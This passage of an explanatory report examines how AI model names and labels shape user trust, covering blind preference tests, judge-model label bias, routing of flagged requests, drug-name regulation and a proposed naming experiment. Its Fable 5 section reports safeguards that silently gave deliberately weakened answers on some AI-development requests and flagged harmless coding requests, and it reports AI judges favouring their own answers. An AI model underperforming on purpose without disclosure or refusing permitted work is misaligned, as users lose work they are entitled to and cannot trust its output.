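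This gap is too small to support Surge AI's conclusion that raters had "a clear preference for GPT-4o". If they had no preference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in eight, even if every conversation is treated as independent. The evidence that the models behaved differently is much stronger. Raters found at least some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's. They also tended to find GPT-4o more casual and GPT-5 more professional, and they flagged more than half of both models' replies as robotic.

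The website and Surge AI's study lean in opposite directions, but both found opinion fairly evenly divided. Neither suggests that most people would find GPT-5 much worse if they didn't know its name. Individuals can still have strong preferences when the overall split is even. One of Surge AI's raters felt that GPT-4o understood an unspoken vulnerability in the prompt, while another, who wanted practical advice, disliked its emotional padding. The people who protested may have been a minority with a strong and accurate sense of what they liked.

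### Lower ranks for more thinking

Scale AI collects its blind votes during ordinary chats. The application occasionally offers to compare the model a person is using with another one, and it hides both names until the person votes. A model's rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a later analysis of 22 entries, separates GPT-5 Chat from the reasoning model, which Scale AI calls simply GPT-5. GPT-5 Chat is the non-reasoning version used in ChatGPT. The analysis tested the reasoning model at three levels of effort. The first column of ranks adjusts for answer length, formatting and loading time.

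| Version | Rank allowing for style | Rank not allowing for style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 |

Users ranked GPT-5 lower the longer it thought. Scale AI says the pattern holds with or without adjusting for style, but low and medium effort tie in one of the two rankings. The low ranks don't seem to be limited to casual chats. When Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts to test the models, the reasoning version of GPT-5 won most of its comparisons against only one of twelve opponents, o4-mini.

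"Users rank GPT-5 first" and "users rank GPT-5 near the bottom" are both accurate reports of the same ranking because they describe different models that share a name. Someone who read either claim in a headline could not tell whether it applied to the model they were using.

People in this test liked answers from the highest setting least, although users who see a mode menu running from low to high will reasonably expect the highest setting to give the best answers. Most of the prompts were fairly easy, and in the technical report, extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones. Scale AI also notes that OpenAI designed the reasoning version of GPT-5 partly for programming and agents, although that version did no better on the coding prompts in these chats.

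Votes measure which answer people liked, not whether it was right. Longer reasoning might produce a more accurate answer that readers find dry. Someone who chose low effort because of these ranks could get answers that are more pleasant but contain more errors.

### Why a test with the names showing is also needed

Even when the names are hidden, an answer's length and loading time may influence people's choices. In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI controlled for length and formatting. This suggests that they may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought, so loading time could affect them much as the label "Thinking" does.

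Regular users may also recognise a model by its style. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day could probably identify it by its emojis. Surge AI does not report asking its raters to guess which model wrote each answer. In Scale AI's comparisons, one of the two answers always came from the model the person had just been using, so its style was fresh in their mind.

Even a perfectly blinded test shows only how people judge answers without a name. To measure what the name adds, researchers would need to repeat the test with names showing, using the same answers and similar raters. They should also swap the names for some raters. The percentages here are invented, except the first, which is close to what Surge AI found with ties excluded.

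| What raters see | Share who prefer GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No names | 53% |
| Correct names | 61% |
| Swapped names | 45% |

In this example, labelling an answer GPT-4o raises the share of raters who choose it by about 8 percentage points. A researcher who had only the second row might credit the whole 61% to better answers, while one who had only the first would miss the influence of the name. If all three rows showed about 53%, the protests would look like a reaction to changed behaviour, at least among people like the raters. The test would need some wrong answers to measure reliance as well.

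Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 students to compare answers from Claude Haiku, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to ten digital circuit problems. The students knew which model had written each answer and chose which two to compare. On the first seven problems, all three models were wrong, yet 68% of the students' judgements rated at least one answer correct. GPT received the most votes for correctness overall.

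A 68% rate of accepting wrong answers is high for people who had studied the subject. The question's wording may have raised it, because asking which model was correct encourages people to pick one, even though "None of them" was an option. The names may have raised it too, since the students were comparing Anthropic's lowest tier with an OpenAI model labelled Pro. But nobody judged the same answers without names, so the study can't separate the effect of the names from that of confident, well-organised explanations.

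Two studies have tested whether names sway AI judges, models that grade other models' answers and so help produce the rankings that users read. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts with no names, correct names or false ones. The name Claude tended to raise a post's score and the name Gemini to lower it, whichever model had written the post, and false names shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models rank eight answers to each of 200 medical questions. Judges placed their own answer an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when correct names were shown, so names had little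 effect on self-preference. This result is compatible with the first study's, because the measure would miss a preference that all the judges shared. If every judge moved Claude's answer up one place on seeing its name, the gap between Claude's ranking of it and the others' would not change. The second study therefore leaves open whether some names help or hurt with every judge, as the small first study suggests.

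### When a different model answers

Since launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has had an Opus model answer the requests that Fable's safeguards flag. At first, Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests about biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company promised to tell users whenever Opus answered. It had set the safeguards cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests too.

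Requests involving some AI model development worked differently. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch documentation, which said the safeguards for this work would "not be visible to the user". Fable itself would answer, but less effectively. An affected user would have seen the right model name above a deliberately weakened answer, and might have concluded that Fable was bad at the task.

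Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch, following a US government export-control directive. When it restored access, it added a stricter cybersecurity check, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged harmless coding requests more often. In August it began sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable in biology.

The arrangement still applies to Fable 5.2. Similar switches now also happen from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to older Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The hidden limits seem to be gone, since Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists AI development among the subjects that cause a visible switch.

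Users see a notice when a switch happens, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The safeguards also check files, web results and anything else the model reads, so something the user never typed can trigger a switch. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Companies that build their own products on Claude have to set up any substitute model themselves, so their customers may not see the same labels.

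These labels make Anthropic's arrangement easier to learn from than the GPT-5 router was at launch, but they help only if people read them and know to trust Opus 4.8 differently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 30. If Fable is right 95% of the time and the Opus model that replaces it 90%, only Opus's answers are worth checking. A user who doesn't notice the switch and leaves Opus's answers unchecked loses an extra 5 minutes if 5 of 100 answers come from Opus, and a biologist who gets 60 of 100 from Opus loses an extra hour.

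Switching also affects the test scores that people see beside a model's name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Blocked questions may have counted as wrong, since software that connects to Claude directly gets no substitute answer by default.

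On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, compared with 17.6% of those that the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, though the two sets may not have been equally hard. The combined score of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks involved a switch, three times the 5% ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. Results should be closer to 22.8% for a person whose work never triggers the safeguards and closer to 17.6% for a security researcher.

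## Whether AI companies should weigh reliance when naming models

Anthropic labels each reply with the name of the model that wrote it, and Anthropic chose that name. Companies already look for names that people can remember and that no rival owns. They could also consider whether a name leads users to accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones.

### Reasons to consider reliance

Many people see a model's name in a headline or above a reply but never read its documentation or test scores. Because the name is all they know about the model, companies have a reason to consider how it affects reliance. This argument is weaker for people who stay with the default in ChatGPT, since some of them may know only the name ChatGPT. It is stronger when one person chooses for many, such as an office manager who picks a model for forty colleagues.

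A company can also change a name more easily before release. Afterwards it has to replace the name in software, contracts and advertising, and customers may keep using the old one. Tesla spent more than three years in a dispute with California before it dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing there. But a company that picks a modest name on a hunch may just replace over-reliance with under-reliance, so it would need to measure both.

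Other industries already face regulation of their product names. California's motor-vehicle department found "Autopilot" misleading, and regulators in Europe and the United States banned "light" from cigarette packs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers even the sound of an invented drug name, so by its standard, AI companies could not defend a name like "Opus" just by saying that it makes no factual claim.

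### Reasons to leave it out

A company can't tell whether to replace a name like Opus, or whether a grander or plainer one would be better, without an experiment that varies only the AI model's name and counts the wrong answers users accept. Companies could run this experiment themselves, since they have the models, the users and the candidate names.

Experience may also matter more than a name, as the Beta example suggested. Regular users carry over what they learned from earlier models, so someone who has used Claude for two years may hardly react to a new tier label. A name probably matters most to new users, who have no such experience, and on subjects where errors are hard to spot, because even regular users learn little if they don't notice mistakes.

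Names must also meet other requirements. David Placek, the founder of the naming agency Lexicon Branding, told Petit (2024), in *This guy named Febreze, Blackberry, and Sonos*, that a name has to be memorable, work across cultures and clear three or four trademark classes. He said this gets harder every year as companies register more names. If a company also rejected every name that might affect reliance, it could have none left. It could instead consider reliance when choosing among the few names that meet the other requirements.

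Descriptive names can date quickly, too. Placek predicted in 2024 that "AI" at the end of a product's name would start to feel dated after another year or so. Names that only give an order are less prone to this. Willems points to venture-capital funding rounds, where Series A, B and C have lasted because the letters describe only sequence. Canon left gaps between its 1D, 5D and 7D cameras, so it could add a 6D without renaming the others. Willems concedes that labels like Standard and Max feel generic, while a metaphor such as Haiku and Sonnet belongs to one company.

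### When comfort helps and when it doesn't

The naming firm Lexicon named Pentium, BlackBerry and Febreze, and has worked for several AI start-ups. In Digiday's *Lexicon's David Placek on AI nomenclature and what makes a good name*, Placek said of its AI names, "We just want to make people comfortable". He recommended mixing hard and soft sounds, as in Lexus, to suggest both reliability and ease of use. He praised Microsoft's Copilot because it sounds like an assistant rather than a threat.

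Lexicon also polled about 350 consumers and developers in the United States and Germany. According to Tech Brew's *What makes a good AI name?*, the agency concluded that names from nature, such as Meta's Llama, suggest calm and simplicity, while names beginning with "Co-" suggest competence and a sense of control. Some human names seemed friendly or creative, but people may be less likely to see them as reliable, secure or responsible. The interviews give Lexicon's conclusions but not the poll's questions or percentages. Participants also did not have to accept or reject an AI's answers.

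A company has to give every user the same model name, but a reassuring name can make one user's trust more accurate and another's less accurate, depending on what they already believe. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Someone who assumes it is right 60% of the time and avoids it would benefit from a reassuring name, because they might try the model and find out how good it is. Someone who already assumes 95% would overestimate it even more.

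A soothing name can also reduce checking by making mistakes seem less serious, while a risky-sounding name might do the reverse. In the earlier example, a user who expects 90% accuracy would skip the 2-minute check if a soothing name made a missed error seem to waste 15 minutes instead of 30.

The name Copilot might avoid some of the conflict between reassuring people and reminding them to supervise, because a copilot assists a pilot who remains in charge. One reason to doubt this is that Volvo drivers took their hands off the wheel far more often after a month with a system called Pilot Assist.

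Lexicon's commercial advice also sometimes favours caution, warning companies against names that promise more than the product delivers. The same advice follows from contrast theory. Placek also told Petit that a funny name won't calm someone who fears AI, and that what a company calls its products doesn't change whether it is innovative.

### Five ways to name a model

The table compares five options. The risks are predictions from related research, since nobody has tested these kinds of names against one another.

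| Option | Example | Risk of over-reliance | Risk of under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly ordered tiers | Flash-Lite, Flash | Users skip checks on the top tier | Users reject good answers from the bottom tier |
| Task-based name | Gemini 4 Neon for cyber | Users skip checks on the named task | Users avoid the model for other tasks it does well |
| Human name | Claude | Users follow advice because the adviser seems to care | Users think the model is less reliable |
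| One name with a router | GPT-5 at launch | Users trust the weaker model as much as the stronger one | Users blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes |
| Stated limit in the name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Users stop noticing the limit | Users doubt too many right answers |

Plainly ordered tiers are the best way to help people pick a model, but they don't show how much the tiers differ or how models from different generations compare.

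A task-based name could help users judge how reliable a model is for each kind of work, which a general name can't do. But a model called "Tax" might be right about ordinary deductions and wrong about foreign inheritances, and the name would cover both. Such names also suit specialised versions better than general models, which people use for thousands of tasks.

The evidence on human names conflicts. People were more willing to follow a robo-adviser named Alex than a nameless one, but Lexicon's poll suggests that human names can make AI seem less dependable. The results may differ because people can feel that an adviser cares without thinking it is accurate. Until someone measures how often users accept wrong answers, a company can't know whether a human name is more likely to make them rely on a model too much or too little.

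With a router, users have no tiers to misread, but they must apply one accuracy estimate to several models. Suppose the stronger model is right 98% of the time and the weaker one 88%, and checks take as long as before. If the router sends 60% of questions to the stronger model, overall accuracy is 94%, just above the break-even point of 93.3%. A user who knows only this average checks nothing and loses an extra 64 minutes per 100 answers to the weaker model's errors. If the router sends only 40% to the stronger model, the average falls to 92%, so the user checks everything and wastes 56 minutes per 100 answers on checking the stronger model's. Showing which model answered would prevent both losses if the user knew how accurate each one was.

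A warning in a model's name, such as "Check Answers" in brackets, reaches people who never read warnings elsewhere. However, it is the same above every answer, so users may learn to ignore it. People also shorten names in conversation, and the part in brackets is the easiest to drop. If a company added "Check Answers" to all its models, users could not tell from the warning which model needs checking most.

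Companies could also keep the name simple and put the information in a separate label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, prototype labels modelled on European energy labels. The labels rated image-recognition models on properties such as prediction quality and resource use. The participants liked the labels' simplicity but sometimes misunderstood them, and they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. One called the label consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". A label could show accuracy by subject, which a name has no room for, but these interviews didn't test whether it would change which AI outputs people accept.

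### How the FDA reviews drug names

The FDA reviews a drug's proposed brand name before the drug goes on sale. It can give a tentative answer early, but it accepts the name only when it approves the drug. According to the FDA's *Drug Name Review*, one office looks for names that people could confuse with those of other drugs, and another looks for names that overstate a drug's benefits or play down its risks.

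FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) explains how the agency checks whether a proposed drug name could cause confusion. The agency uses software to score how similar two names look and sound, and treats a score of 70% or more as highly similar. Its staff also respond to simulated prescriptions that contain the proposed name. The FDA generally advises against numbers in names, because a pharmacist might read a "3" as three tablets or three days.

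Drug companies sometimes sell one active ingredient under two names. The FDA warns that a patient could then take both drugs and overdose, because neither patient nor doctor realises they are the same. Fable and Mythos carry a similar but milder risk. Someone who asks both for an opinion may take their agreement as confirmation, although both answers came from the same underlying model.

The FDA also wants evidence that people understand any suffix a company adds, and recommends reusing familiar ones, such as XR for "extended release". AI companies have no shared meanings for their suffixes, and OpenAI alone uses Pro to mean several things.

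The FDA looks for drug names that exaggerate how effective or safe a drug is, or suggest without proof that it is better than others. For example, it would object to "cure", or anything that sounds like it, in the name of a drug that only treats the symptoms of a chronic disease. It also considers what the sounds of a name suggest, and cites experiments by Klink and by Yorkston and Menon as evidence that sounds can influence people.

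For companies that want to submit data, the FDA suggests an experiment with three names: the proposed one, a neutral one and an extreme one that clearly misrepresents the drug. Participants say how safe and effective each drug sounds and how likely they would be to prescribe it. They all respond to the neutral name first, then half see the proposed name before the extreme one and half see them in reverse order. If even the extreme name doesn't change their answers, the experiment probably can't detect overstatement. The method measures impressions and intentions, so it wouldn't show whether a doctor watches a patient less closely because of a name.

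RPM Report's *The Name of the Game* said in 2006 that the FDA had historically rejected about a third of proposed drug names, though a later article from the same publisher put the approval rate for companies' preferred names at 86%.

The FDA was reviewing drug names for overstatement before it had finished its own research on the effect. Brennan (2020), in *'CurAll' or 'Bestmab'*, reported that the agency planned to study how drug names influence patients and professionals. The FDA's *Research Pending Peer Review and Publication* lists that study as complete but unpublished. This is a precedent for acting on names while evidence is limited. But a mix-up between drugs can kill a patient, and the FDA already reviews every new prescription drug. Chatbots have no similar approval process, and a long review would make little sense for a model that its maker replaces after seven weeks.

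### Laws against deceptive marketing

General consumer law could already apply to an AI model's name. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect which product they choose or how they behave towards it. The FTC does not have to prove that the claim misled anyone in particular.

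The federal ban on deceptive trade practices covers product names. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered a company to stop calling its coats "Alpacuna" because the name suggested that they contained vicuña, an expensive wool. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court told the commission to consider whether extra wording could solve the problem without banning the name. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" similarly keeps the name and adds a clarification.

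The FTC has also acted on descriptions of AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Under these rules, "Opus" is probably safe, because it makes no specific claim. "Robot Doctor" would not be, unless the company could show that the model performed like a doctor. A tier label falls in between because it implies that one model ranks above another, so a company that sold a weaker model as its higher tier could be violating the rules.

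The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also covers a product's overall presentation, which can mislead even when every stated fact is correct. The practice must be likely to change a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. Choosing a subscription because of the word "Pro" would fit that definition, but accepting an answer without checking it fits less easily. The American test may cover over-reliance more directly because it includes how people behave towards a product as well as whether they buy it.

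### "Super Intelligence"

While regulators were objecting to overstated names, President Trump ordered US federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in websites, reports and other official communications. The order did not change which technologies the law covers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. A simple program that recommends which forms to fill in could therefore be called "Super Intelligence", although "superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond any human's.

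Trump said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley were also worried about public opposition to AI and data centres. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé warned in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) that "super" could worry people more.

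None of this shows how the term affects reliance. Someone who reads "Super Intelligence" above a government chatbot might expect fewer mistakes and check less, or feel uneasy and check more. Langer and colleagues found that the general term for a system can change how much people trust it, so the effect is worth testing.

Comparing users before and after the order would be unreliable, partly because agencies have not switched terms consistently. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" both appeared on the same State Department page. California has ordered its own agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A better study would show people the same chatbot, randomly labelled with one term or the other.

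### A test to run before release

A company could use the same method to choose a model's name. It would collect one model's answers to questions with known solutions and plant realistic errors in some of the answers. Each participant would see the same set of answers under one randomly assigned name. If the company ran the test before release, the model's reputation couldn't distort the result because nobody would have read news about it, although participants may already know the family name.

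The experiment should include the candidate names, a neutral code and, as in the FDA's design, one absurdly boastful name. Participants should be able to check an answer by spending extra time, and should earn more for correct decisions, with the stakes set so that checking and not checking are about equally worthwhile. The main outcomes would be over-reliance and under-reliance.

Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers under one name, and the company wants to know if another name raises this to 45%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed per name:

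16 × r × (1 − r) ÷ d²

Here r is the average of the two rates, 0.425, and d is the difference between them, 0.05. The formula gives about 1,560 people per name if each person judges one wrong answer. An experiment of that size would detect a true five-point rise 80% of the time. At an illustrative $5 per person, comparing two names would cost about $15,600. If the experiment found identical rates for both names, a true rise of up to about 3.5 points would still be plausible.

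Participants could also judge more answers each, though researchers learn less from ten judgements by one person than from ten by different people, because some people accept nearly everything. The total number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × k, where m is the number of judgements per person and k is the correlation between them. With ten wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, and about 440 people per name would be enough. Detecting a fall in under-reliance from 10% to 8%, with 40 right answers each and the same correlation, would take about 720 people per name. A company could therefore study both errors with about 720 people per name, each judging 50 answers.

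The company could tell some participants after each answer whether it was right, then compare the names again at the end to see whether experience outweighs the name. It should also vary the subjects and the planted errors, since one unusually convincing mistake could skew the results of a small set.

The company should decide before the experiment how to weigh over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) against under-reliance (rejecting right ones). Suppose the grander name raises over-reliance by five percentage points and lowers under-reliance by two. If the model is right 80% of the time, then in every 100 answers users would accept one more wrong answer and reject 1.6 fewer right ones. The plainer name is then better if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.
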